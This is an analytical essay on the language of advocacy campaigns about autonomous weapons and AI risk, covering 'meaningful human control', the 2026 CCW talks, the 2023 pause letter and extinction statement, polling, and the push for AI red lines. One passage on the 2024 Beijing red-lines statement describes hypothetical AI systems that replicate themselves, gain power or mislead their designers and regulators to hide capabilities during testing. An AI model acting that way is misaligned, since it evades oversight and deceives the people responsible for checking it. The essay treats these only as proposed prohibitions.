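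The word "lethal" has also caused problems. A weapon that selects its own targets may destroy a radar or injure somebody without killing anyone, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, usually leaves the word out. In the December draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a system still counted as lethal if it could be used only to damage objects or cause injury. But the group's final report of September 2026 describes a system that can engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life". Read by itself, that wording excludes weapons that can injure but not kill.

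The final wording may also make it impossible to say in advance which machines make up a weapon, as the international lawyer Aurel Sari points out in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The December draft covered a "functionally integrated" combination of weapons and components, which implied that the weapon needed each component to work. The final wording requires only that they operate together. For example, one sensor might find a target, a computer elsewhere might check it, and whichever launcher is nearest might fire. Equipment that only gathers data might then need a legal review as part of a weapon. The neutral phrase "lethal autonomous weapon systems" kept the talks going for more than a decade, but states still haven't settled what it covers.

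### "Meaningful human control"

Article 36, a British organisation in the campaign, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. (The organisation is named after the treaty provision that obliges states to review the legality of new weapons.) Unlike "killer robots" and "lethal autonomous weapons systems", which refer to things that states might restrict, the phrase refers to something that people must keep. It therefore turns a prohibition into a positive duty, which governments can accept more easily because none of them wants to argue that human control need not be meaningful.

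The phrase also makes it less urgent to decide how autonomous a weapon must be before it counts. A commander who checks an area for civilians and then sends a weapon there for ten minutes may have meaningful control, even if the weapon picks the moment to strike, but probably wouldn't after releasing the same weapon over a city for a day.

Many governments took up the phrase, and the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) urges states to preserve such control. The United States preferred its own term, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which a Pentagon directive has required since 2012. American officials have argued that what matters is whether a weapon does what its commander intends, since automated functions can be more accurate than manual ones. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, reports in *Russia and US continue to block concrete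 measures* that both countries objected to references to human control in an earlier outcome document.

The drafters compromised on "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines a noun from each side with an adjective vague enough to commit nobody to much. In September 2025, delegates were still debating what the phrase meant, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025). Under the December draft, which gave the phrase some content, states should limit the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a system can carry out by itself. The system should not be able to change its mission significantly through learning in the field, and people should be able to deactivate it in time. These limits would constrain a commander far more than the phrase would,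 but negotiators can delete them and keep the phrase.

The United States and Russia forced out a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI, according to a Washington Post report relayed in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026), which also relays the Post's account, adds that on the last day of the September talks, American and Russian diplomats also removed requirements that systems operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" way and that users consider ethics. Each country brought about ten lawyers to a closed session, and smaller delegations couldn't keep up with the edits.

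Tan adds that several of the deleted provisions resembled parts of the Pentagon's own 2023 directive, which President Trump had ordered officials to update. So the dispute was about the safeguards themselves as well as terminology. The United States helped to delete safeguards much like those in its own rules, and a different adjective before "control" would not have prevented that. Even so, the language of human control has spread, and later campaigns about AI in general reused it.

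### "Digital dehumanisation"

By the early 2020s the campaign was also talking about "digital dehumanisation", meaning reducing people to data that machines use to make decisions about them. The extreme case is a weapon that attacks anyone who matches a stored pattern of heat, movement or facial features. The term also covers police facial recognition, automated border checks and software that scores benefit claimants, which gives digital-rights and racial-justice groups a reason to join a campaign about weapons. It also covers weapons that police might use, whereas the CCW draft is about armed conflict.

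Governments have left this term out more than they have fought over it. The December 2025 draft contains neither "dehumanisation" nor "dignity". Its closest language is a recommendation to reduce unintended bias, including in data sets, and a mention of ethical considerations.

Unlike an argument about errors, the objection behind the term would still apply if the software improved, because even a perfectly accurate weapon treats a person as a set of measurements. But the term is abstract and hard to picture. The surveys on autonomous weapons also suggest that many people would set dignity aside if the machine made fewer mistakes.

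The campaign's emphasis shifted over time, although the periods overlap and the public name stayed the same. In terms of Entman's four parts of a frame, the problem around 2013 was machines that couldn't tell civilians from soldiers, the cause was the lack of human judgment and accountability, the moral response was shock that a machine should decide to kill, and the remedy was a pre-emptive ban. As the talks went on, delegates heard more about militaries giving up control and about a duty to keep it. In 2019 the campaign proposed a treaty that combined this duty with prohibitions.

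In the 2020s campaigners widened their definition of the problem to include machines that sort and profile people, so the institutions that design and buy such systems could also be blamed. Meanwhile, they narrowed one of their demands, concentrating on prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people. The name "Stop Killer Robots" fits all of these positions, but a newcomer would guess only the earliest.

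### "Slaughterbots"

In November 2017, as the expert group held its first meeting, campaigners in Geneva screened a short film called *Slaughterbots*. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had made it with the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies. In the film, a cheerful executive shows an audience a palm-sized drone that recognises faces and carries just enough explosive to pierce a skull. Unknown attackers then use swarms of these drones to kill politicians and students. Russell says at the end that the technologies already exist and that someone only has to combine and miniaturise them.

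The film gave the campaign a second symbol, a weapon that looks like a toy quadcopter. This corrected a fault in the first symbol, which brought the Terminator to mind. The film also implied a different harm. Campaigners had warned that machines would kill the wrong people by mistake, but the film's drones are frightening because they find exactly the people their owners want dead. A viewer could reasonably wonder whether the campaign objected to autonomous weapons for being inaccurate or for being too accurate.

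Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who had helped write the Pentagon directive, criticised the film in the magazine IEEE Spectrum. He accepted that somebody could build such a drone, but thought governments were unlikely to mass-produce them for killing civilians. He also expected defenders to find countermeasures, some as simple as netting, and doubted that a treaty would stop terrorists. Russell and three colleagues replied in the same magazine that arms makers would produce the drones in huge numbers unless governments prevented it. They argued that terrorists would probably get the drones once they were cheap and plentiful, and that a treaty would keep them from becoming so.

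The war in Ukraine has since given each side some support. Armies there use small explosive drones in enormous numbers, as the film's makers feared, and hang nets over roads to stop them, as Scharre expected. But most of those drones have human pilots, so the war is only a partial test. The film attracted attention, but that doesn't show whether it changed any government's position, and it could have made officials who shared Scharre's doubts trust the campaign less.

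### Landmines and blinding lasers

Several of the campaign's leaders had worked against landmines, and they borrowed much of their method from that work. The landmine campaign had a familiar word for the weapon and photographs of people who had lost their legs. CCW members tightened their rules on mines in 1996 but could not agree on a ban. Canada then invited willing states to negotiate outside the CCW, and they adopted a treaty banning anti-personnel mines in 1997 without the United States, Russia or China.

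Blinding lasers were easier to ban. CCW members did so in 1995, before any army had used them widely. People can easily imagine being blinded, and the protocol covers only laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. Armies kept the lasers they used to measure distances and guide bombs, so they gave up little.

The political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer argue in *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2021) that autonomous weapons fit this model badly. Autonomy is a function that many kinds of weapon can have, so there is no single device to ban. The campaign also began without victims to photograph, its warnings about indiscriminate killing may become outdated, and armies expect large advantages from autonomy. Rosert and Sauer would rather the campaign emphasize human control and dignity.

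Events since then mostly support their diagnosis. Sari's example of a weapon spread across a network shows how hard it is to define the limits of a function. There are now reported victims. Asser Institute's *[Op-ed] “AI Is killing autonomously. Time for new rules* (2026) mentions a drone swarm that killed at least two combatants near Bakhmut and a Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. But wounds from autonomous and piloted drones look the same, so a photograph can't show that the weapon was autonomous, whereas a missing leg can show that someone stepped on a mine.

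The comparison is less discouraging in other respects. Blinding lasers show that a ban doesn't have to wait for many victims. The mine treaty also defines anti-personnel mines partly by function, as mines that explode when a person comes near or touches them. ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), published on the organisation's law blog on 3 December, uses the mine treaty's adjective when it calls for a prohibition on "anti-personnel" autonomous weapons. Such a ban would let armies keep systems that shoot down missiles, and it depends less on measuring how autonomous a machine is. But armies also want to attack soldiers, so they would give up much more than they did with blinding lasers.

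Rosert and Sauer's proposed solution has less support than their account of the problem. The campaign has made human control central to its demands for years, but the talks still stalled.

The landmine model appeals partly because a whole category of weapon can become disreputable. *Too brutal for war* (Allison, Herzog and Sukin, 2026) tested public attitudes to such categories by showing 1,046 American adults descriptions of military strikes that randomly varied the weapon, the expected civilian casualties and the chance of success. Casualties had the largest effect, but with everything else equal, people still preferred cyber attacks and conventional strikes to cluster munitions, and cluster munitions to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The experiment did not include autonomous weapons. The categories people disliked also had decades of history and law attached to them, so the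 results can't show whether a campaign name could produce a similar aversion.

### The review conference of November 2026

The CCW's seventh review conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026, had to decide whether to start negotiating a treaty. In September, the campaign's research team, Automated Decision Research, had counted more than 70 states that accepted the draft elements as a basis for negotiations (*Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). Midway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots reported that 98 states supported a legally binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes the 98 more cautiously, as supporting or open to negotiating one. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and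 Panama led the push for a binding protocol.

The CCW works by consensus, so any one of its 128 members can block a decision. JURIST reports that the United States favoured voluntary norms and that Russia argued existing law already governs the weapons. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the final night of the talks. It was written for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty. At about two in the morning, the text included a proposal to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

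The experts will spend 2027 and 2028 working out an instrument, and states will decide afterwards whether to make it legally binding. The Swiss presidency called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

Individual words clearly mattered that night, but "negotiate" and "elaborate" are different commitments. Russia was refusing to commit to negotiating, and would presumably have objected to a synonym for "negotiate" as well.

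The campaign's name alone can't explain why the 98 states reached a different position from Russia and the United States, since all of them had heard "killer robots" for equally long. The official text put to a vote also used the neutral phrase throughout. The slogan was still attracting coverage, as in the Associated Press report *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026). It may have won over some of the 98 governments or irritated others, but there is no campaign under a drier name to compare it with.

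If the conference had agreed to negotiate a treaty, the name would not have deserved all the credit either, because drones had become central to the war in Ukraine and both the UN Secretary-General and Pope Leo XIV had pressed governments to act. The outcome also depends on the forum. In the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto, a resolution on autonomous weapons passed by 166 votes to 3 in December 2024. Løvold concludes that states that are serious about a treaty must now pursue it outside the CCW. They may then get one without Russia or the United States, as happened with landmines, and with the campaign still using the name it has had since 2012.

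## “Pause” and “extinction risk”: the two open letters of 2023

In 2023 campaigners began to ask for limits on AI in general as well as on weapons. The Future of Life Institute, which had made *Slaughterbots* with Stuart Russell, published an open letter on 22 March, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter named an action but was vague about the danger. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that named a danger but contained almost no demands. Russell and Yoshua Bengio, one of the world's most cited computer scientists, advised on the letter and signed the statement.

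In *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the institute asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to cover every major developer, and it wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't act quickly. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. The letter's reasons for a pause include propaganda, lost jobs and "nonhuman minds" that might replace us, but none of them uses the word "extinction".

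The demand's specific terms were open to dispute. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, complained in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. The institute replied in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the amount of computation used in training is a good proxy, so a pause could apply above some threshold. It also conceded that the safety work would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". The six-month figure therefore wasn't an estimate of how long the work would take, though it made the request sound modest.

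The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* avoids such disputes by leaving out the details. In 22 words, it makes "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority "alongside" other dangers to whole societies, and gives pandemics and nuclear war as examples. A short preamble explains that people find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the statement is meant to create "common knowledge" of how many experts share this concern. When a concern is common knowledge, each person who holds it knows that the others do too, and so has less to fear from speaking up.

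We can't tell from the number of signatures which text was better at recruiting allies. Goudarzi (2023), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, counted more than 350 names on the statement, against more than 1,000 who had signed the letter in March. The letter now has 31,810. But anyone could sign the letter, and pranksters added names to it, including Chinese president Xi Jinping's, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. The center sought prominent signatories for the statement and confirmed each one.

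In an online discussion titled *Statement on AI extinction signed by AGI labs top academics*, one participant, who had signed the March letter and still liked it, thought a simpler statement made it easier to build a broad coalition and keep the debate on topic. This is only one person's view, but it is plausible because every extra clause gives somebody a reason not to sign.

### The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war

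The second half of the statement lists AI with pandemics and nuclear war, dangers that governments already plan for, which makes the warning harder to dismiss as science fiction. In May 2023 people had fresh memories of COVID-19, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine had revived fears of nuclear war. The comparison also supports acting early. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, pointed out that pandemics "were not on the public's radar before COVID-19" and that countries had successfully cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war.

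"Alongside" could mean that AI is as dangerous as nuclear war or just that it belongs on the same list. The press release's headline made the stronger claim, that the risk is "on Scale with Nuclear War".

Neither comparison implies a ban. Governments try to limit pandemics with disease surveillance and vaccines, and arms-control treaties have left several countries with nuclear weapons. Nor does either comparison suggest that a company is to blame. Of Entman's four parts of a frame, the statement includes a problem and a judgment of its importance, but it gives the cause only as "AI" and the remedy only as "mitigating". Someone who wants to outlaw advanced AI can sign the statement, and so can someone who thinks responsible companies should build advanced AI carefully.

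To comply with the March letter, Sam Altman of OpenAI would have had to stop training anything better than the model his company had just released. The May statement required no company to change what it was doing, so Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic could all sign it. (Meta's leaders did not.) The company heads' signatures were still valuable to the center, because a warning from the people building the systems is hard to dismiss as ignorant or hostile to technology.

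The same signatures made critics suspicious. An essay in Undark asked why "Dr. Frankenstein is holding the pitchfork" and suggested that warning about a hypothetical threat is far easier for companies than dealing with the harm they already do.

In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued that if the signatories believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the company heads among them should shut down their data centres. If the signatories thought the danger was further off, as Lazar and colleagues suspected most did, then the harms AI was already causing were more urgent, and a global priority ought to be urgent as well as important. Lazar and colleagues also objected that "risk from AI" suggests a machine acting alone, when people misusing AI are likely to do serious damage much sooner.

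The first half of the dilemma is awkward for the company heads. The second half is weaker, because a distant danger can still need attention now if the preparations take a long time, as Hendrycks argued about pandemics. But Lazar and colleagues had found a drawback of demanding nothing, which was that anyone could ask the signatories why they were carrying on as before, and nothing in the text helped them answer.

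### What Americans thought of the two texts

In April 2023, YouGov asked 1,000 Americans whether they supported a pause, giving each person one of three versions of the question. Support was 57 percent when the question mentioned only "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development", 61 percent when it mentioned the letter's thousand technology leaders and their fears, and 60 percent when it also included the critics' reply. With about 333 people per version, the margin of error on the difference between two versions is about 7 points, so the leaders' endorsement may have raised support slightly or not at all.

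A much larger YouGov poll earlier that month, which used the second version, had found 69 percent support. Support was 8 points lower in the later poll, perhaps because different questions came before this one or because the letter was no longer news. All three versions said "pause", so the experiment couldn't show whether "stop" or "ban" would have been less popular.

For *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, Elsey and Moss (2023) surveyed 2,444 adults for Rethink Priorities, an American research organisation. They told people that some technology leaders wanted a pause and others didn't. Support was lower again, at 51 percent, with 25 percent opposed.

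In early June, a few days after the extinction statement appeared, Rethink Priorities showed it to another 2,407 adults. After adjusting the sample to match the population, the researchers estimated that 59 percent of Americans agreed with the statement and 26 percent disagreed. They also asked whether people supported it, and 58 percent did while 22 percent opposed it.

Few of those who agreed seem to have been very frightened. In the same survey, 68 percent worried about AI only a little or not at all in their daily lives. Half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 15 percent or less, and the most common answer was about 1 percent. When Elsey and Moss had asked people in April to pick the most likely cause of human extinction from a list, only 4 percent chose AI, while 42 percent chose nuclear war. Many people who accepted the comparison with nuclear war presumably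 wouldn't have thought of it themselves.

YouGov's April poll shows that naming a possible cause can raise concern about extinction. In the poll, 43 percent were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race in general, but 46 percent were concerned about AI ending it and 66 percent about nuclear weapons doing so. Anyone who worries that nuclear weapons will end humanity should also worry that humanity will end, so the figures for specific causes should be no higher than the general one. Naming a cause apparently makes extinction easier to imagine. A poll that quotes the statement will therefore measure some concern that the statement itself has just prompted.

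For *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, Rethink Priorities asked 1,101 new respondents to explain their answers and categorized the comments of the 342 who disagreed. Of those 342, 36 percent said other problems mattered more, and many mentioned climate change. Another 23.4 percent rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, and 21.6 percent thought AI wasn't a threat yet. Smaller groups expected humans to stay in control (8.8 percent), pointed to AI's benefits (8.8 percent) or thought machines without feelings or real intelligence couldn't do such harm (5 percent), and 2.9 percent mentioned science fiction. Some comments fell into more than one group.

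These percentages are shares of the people who disagreed, so the 23.4 percent who denied that AI would cause extinction were about 80 people, or 7 percent of everyone asked. More people objected to the ranking, including one who wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad". The comparison made the warning respectable, but it may therefore also have given part of the public its main reason to reject it. The survey can't confirm this, because nobody saw a version without the comparison and people's explanations may be rationalisations. The researchers suggested experiments that would vary the comparison and the word "extinction". Other organisations later used MaxDiff surveys to rank extinction messages against alternatives.

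The coding may also explain an odd age pattern. In YouGov's poll, 60 percent of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, twice the share among people aged 65 and over. Yet in Rethink Priorities' June survey, adults aged 18 to 24 were the most likely to disagree with the statement. Among those who disagreed in the follow-up, 43.3 percent of the younger half said other problems came first, compared with 27.8 percent of the older half. Young people may find the danger more believable and still object to a list of global priorities that leaves out climate change. The researchers hadn't planned the age comparison, so it needs repeating.

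Later uses of the sentence fit this explanation. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) report that 70 percent of American voters agreed with it in July 2023, but only about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates did in 2024. They also put it to people attending Nate Soares's Harvard talk about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Of the 89 who answered both times, 93 percent agreed before the talk and 96 percent afterwards. Agreement with the same words can evidently vary widely between audiences, so 59 percent is not a fixed measure of how well the sentence works.

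### The distraction objection

Critics were accusing campaigners of distracting people from present harms before the Center for AI Safety published its statement. The March letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a well-known paper on language models by Mitchell, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and Angelina McMillan-Major. In response, the four wrote in the DAIR Institute's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* that the harms of AI are already here and result from what people and corporations do. They wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative working conditions. Mitchell told Reuters that ignoring "active harms right now" was a privilege some people don't have.

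Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, argued in the institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause* that hypothetical long-term risks distract from the regulation and enforcement people need today. *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, a June editorial in Nature, made a similar argument. It added that talk of an all-powerful machine flatters AI companies, attracts investment to them and weakens the case for regulating them, partly because it lets executives and technologists dominate the discussion.

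The objection combines several claims that could be true or false separately. One is that people who worry about extinction will worry less about problems such as biased software. Another is that governments and newspapers have limited time and will spend it on the more dramatic subject. The claim about flattery does not depend on either, since a company could benefit from sounding powerful even if nobody forgot about bias.

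Campaigners replied that people can care about both present harms and extinction risk. The March letter had raised propaganda and job losses, and the Future of Life Institute pointed to its support for the European Union's AI Act. *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (Brauner and Chan, 2023) made the same case in Time.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) critiques the objection premise by premise. On hype, it offers a simpler explanation: ChatGPT's success brought in investment, and the faster development that followed made more people worry about extinction. But it accepts that executives who resist regulation and promise to regulate themselves could draw attention away from current harms, as could warnings that deal only with imaginary future systems and openly play down present problems.

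### Hoes and Gilardi's experiments

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi tested the claim about public concern. They ran three online experiments, publishing their hypotheses and methods beforehand. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

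Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or five about benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had used ChatGPT to rewrite all the headlines from real ones in the style of the New York Times, so that the headlines would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were in the next ten years and how much they would matter.

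The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines had also distracted people from present harms, as critics would predict, ratings of those harms should have fallen. In the first experiment, people instead rated AI as 0.18 points more capable of causing present harms. In the second, they rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference was just short of significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses (p = 0.051), and it disappeared in the larger third experiment.

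The third experiment was large enough to be fairly precise. Its estimates of the change in ratings of present harms, for both impact and likelihood, were slightly above zero, and its published figures imply 95 percent margins of error of about 0.3 points. A drop of more than about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale is therefore unlikely. People in every group also rated present harms as more likely than existential ones. Hoes said in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

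This is good evidence against the simplest version of the objection, at least for people who read a few headlines and answer questions straight afterwards. But people can say on a rating scale that they are very worried about everything, whereas a legislator with time for one bill has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI as humanlike, notes that the experiments do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible.

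The warnings seem to have affected government agendas. Barten and Meindertsma, who both campaign on the issue, noted in 2023 that the UN Secretary-General had echoed the May statement's concern and that the British prime minister was putting £100 million into AI safety research, most of it aimed at existential risk. Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety that November. But the funding doesn't show that the money would otherwise have gone to work on bias or jobs. Policymakers had moved away from existential risk by the Paris summit of 2025, according to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*.

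The experiments don't settle the claim about flattery either, though one result gives it a little support. People who read about extinction came away thinking AI was more capable, at least of doing harm. An investor might draw a more favourable conclusion from the same headlines.

### "Pause" as the name of a movement

The March letter also inspired the name of PauseAI, according to Goldman (2026) in *Pause AI and Stop AI*. Joep Meindertsma founded the group in Utrecht, the Netherlands, in May 2023, and it held its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. Goldman also reports that the Future of Life Institute is now its largest single funder. PauseAI combined the letter's call for a pause with the May statement's warning about extinction, and set out to build a mass movement on fear of extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that messages about extinction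 are a poor way to build such a movement.

"Pause" implies that whatever stops will start again. A person who likes using chatbots, or who hopes that AI will cure diseases, can support a pause without giving those things up, while "stop" suggests that they should never have existed. The word also makes the request sound ordinary. The March letter said that society had "hit pause" on other dangerous technologies, and gave human cloning as one example. The institute's FAQ used the example of recombinant DNA in the 1970s, when scientists halted some experiments, met at Asilomar in California to agree on rules and then carried on. That is a better example of a pause, because most countries that prohibited human cloning have made little effort to allow it again.

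Whether a pause is temporary depends on what has to happen before work resumes. The letter asked for at least six months. PauseAI's *About Us* describes the goal as pausing frontier development "until we can prove it's safe" and keep it under democratic control. If nobody ever finds such a proof, this pause would be permanent. Temporary measures can also become permanent, as in Germany, where a three-month moratorium on nuclear power after the 2011 Fukushima accident became part of a complete phase-out. Opponents can reasonably suspect that "pause" is a euphemism for "ban", and some supporters would welcome a ban.

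Others thought a pause was too little. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Soares, answered the March letter with an essay in Time titled "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down". *Mati's introduction to pausing giant AI experiments* lists the essay beside the letter. Yudkowsky disagreed with Lazar and colleagues about nearly everything else, but they all noticed that a few months' delay is a strange thing to ask for if AI might kill everyone soon.

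"Pause" also leaves out who has to pause. *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* objected that a limit set at GPT-4 would hold back OpenAI while its competitors caught up, including companies whose staff had signed the letter. Between countries, the same worry is about China. *Pause AI* reproduces a dialogue from the blog Astral Codex Ten that makes fun of this debate, in which a supporter proposes an enforceable agreement between America and China and the opponent replies that America can't pause unilaterally. The institute answered that six months is too short for anyone to catch up, but this works only for a short pause. PauseAI's longer pause needs an international agreement, which its name doesn't mention.

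People who feared AI also disagreed about the word "pause". Astral Codex Ten described a 2023 debate among people who all thought AI was dangerous and might even destroy the world. They couldn't agree on what a pause was, whether it was possible or whether it would make things better. The word was vague enough to unite them only until they discussed the details. The Future of Life Institute's next big statement on the subject, in 2025, called for a prohibition on superintelligence and listed the conditions for lifting it.

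In 2024, two former members of PauseAI founded Stop AI, a smaller American group with a blunter name. Holly Elmore, who leads the separate organisation PauseAI US, told Goldman that she had thrown them out because they wanted to break the law through civil disobedience. In this case the names matched the tactics, with "pause" for lobbying and legal protest and "stop" for blocking the doors of AI companies. But "stop" doesn't have to mean direct action, since Stop Killer Robots has spent years talking to diplomats.

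The difference didn't help PauseAI much when it was criticised. In April 2026 a man allegedly tried to firebomb Altman's home in San Francisco, and reporters found that he had posted in PauseAI's public chat forum. He had also joined Stop AI's forum. Both groups condemned the attack and said he had never been a member. Goldman's article introduced them together as anti-AI groups "with similar names". Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher and longtime critic of both, told Goldman that apocalyptic talk can radicalise anxious young people even when nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, warned against conflating groups that want a pause or regulation with those that want to destroy technology. Weiss-Blatt's criticism was about the word "extinction", so it can be made of any group that warns of extinction, whether its name includes "pause" or "stop".

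## “Red lines”: a call written without the word extinction, 2024 to 2026

In the open letters of 2023, campaigners had tried a demand that the heads of AI companies wouldn't accept and a warning with almost no demands. Over the next two years, many of the same scientists turned to the phrase "red lines". They used it to call for prohibitions but left governments to negotiate which ones.

In diplomacy, a red line is a boundary that one government announces to another, with at least a hint of what it will do if the other crosses it. In August 2012, for example, President Barack Obama said that using chemical weapons in Syria's civil war would cross a red line for the United States. The boundary was fairly clear, Bashar al-Assad's government was the one likely to cross it, and people expected the United States to attack if it did. A year later, a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of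 people. The United States didn't strike, and Syria instead agreed to hand over its declared chemical weapons. Critics still cite the episode as an example of a government losing credibility by drawing a line it won't defend.

All three parts are harder to settle for AI. Inspectors can find traces of sarin, but showing that a model is too capable requires a disputed test. Whoever crosses the line could be a company, an army or the software itself. No single government can credibly threaten all the others.

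Someone who hears the campaign name "AI red lines" learns that AI must never do certain things, but not what those things are. The name "killer robots" identifies what to oppose but leaves the remedy open.

### Limits on uses and limits on abilities

European rights groups were applying the phrase to AI by January 2021, when about 60 of them asked the European Commission to include red lines in its planned AI law. They meant outright bans on particular uses, such as biometric mass surveillance and predictive policing.

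The EU's AI Act gave them part of what they wanted. Its prohibitions have applied since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, according to The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026). They cover social scoring, the untargeted scraping of facial images, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and live facial recognition by police. The last has exceptions, such as searches for kidnapping victims, so it isn't quite an absolute red line. The bans fit the metaphor well because an identifiable company or public body crosses the line and is fined for it. But as The Next Web points out, they all concern how people use AI, and none limits a system's capabilities.

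Scientists who feared losing control of AI wanted limits on the systems themselves. In March 2024 a group that included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao met in Beijing for the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). They proposed five red lines in their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Under one, no AI system should be able to replicate or upgrade itself unless people expressly approve and take part. Under three others, no system should take actions that "unduly increase its power and influence", substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.

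The fifth line forbids systems that can consistently mislead their designers or regulators about whether they are likely or able to cross the other four. It is meant to make the others enforceable, since a system that could hide its abilities during testing would appear to comply with them all.

Words such as "unduly" and "substantially" leave a lot to decide later, but the statement is more specific about obligations. The scientists put these on people because software can't be deterred the way a government can. Developers would have to show convincingly that their systems won't cross the lines. Governments would register models and training runs above certain thresholds, and a country would keep its access to global markets only if its rules passed an international audit.

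The Beijing scientists used frightening language, warning in their first sentence of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". They presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials the next day, and the officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). The organisers had reason to report a warm reception, and the officials didn't sign anything, but the word "existential" evidently didn't stop them from discussing the proposal.

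### Why the Global Call left out "extinction"

On 22 September 2025 the journalist Maria Ressa, who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN General Assembly. Its organisers were the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), The Future Society, which advises governments on AI, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Stuart Russell founded at Berkeley. The signatories urge governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 and to make sure they are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms".

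The text lists engineered pandemics, disinformation, the manipulation of children, threats to security, mass unemployment and human rights violations. It does not mention extinction. Its closest warning is that it will become increasingly difficult "to exert meaningful human control", a phrase from the campaign against autonomous weapons.

The organisers announced the call in *Global call for AI red lines signed by Nobel laureates*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum where many participants think AI could kill everyone. One commenter was disappointed that the call didn't mention extinction risk, but thought red lines would be a step in the right direction.

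Segerie, the director of CeSIA and one of the call's two lead organisers, replied that the team had "hesitated a lot". It had decided not to centre the message on extinction risk because doing so "would have prevented most of the heads of state and organizations from signing". He added that losing meaningful human control comes before most of the worst outcomes, including extinction, so people could agree on it without agreeing on what would follow. Advisers and early trials with signatories had also suggested that policymakers and the public would find loss of control more concrete.

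Calling this phrase concrete is odd, since diplomats in Geneva have argued for years about what human control of a weapon involves. It may have appealed to former officials because they already knew it. A former foreign minister can sign a text about human control without having to explain a new belief in something colleagues associate with films.

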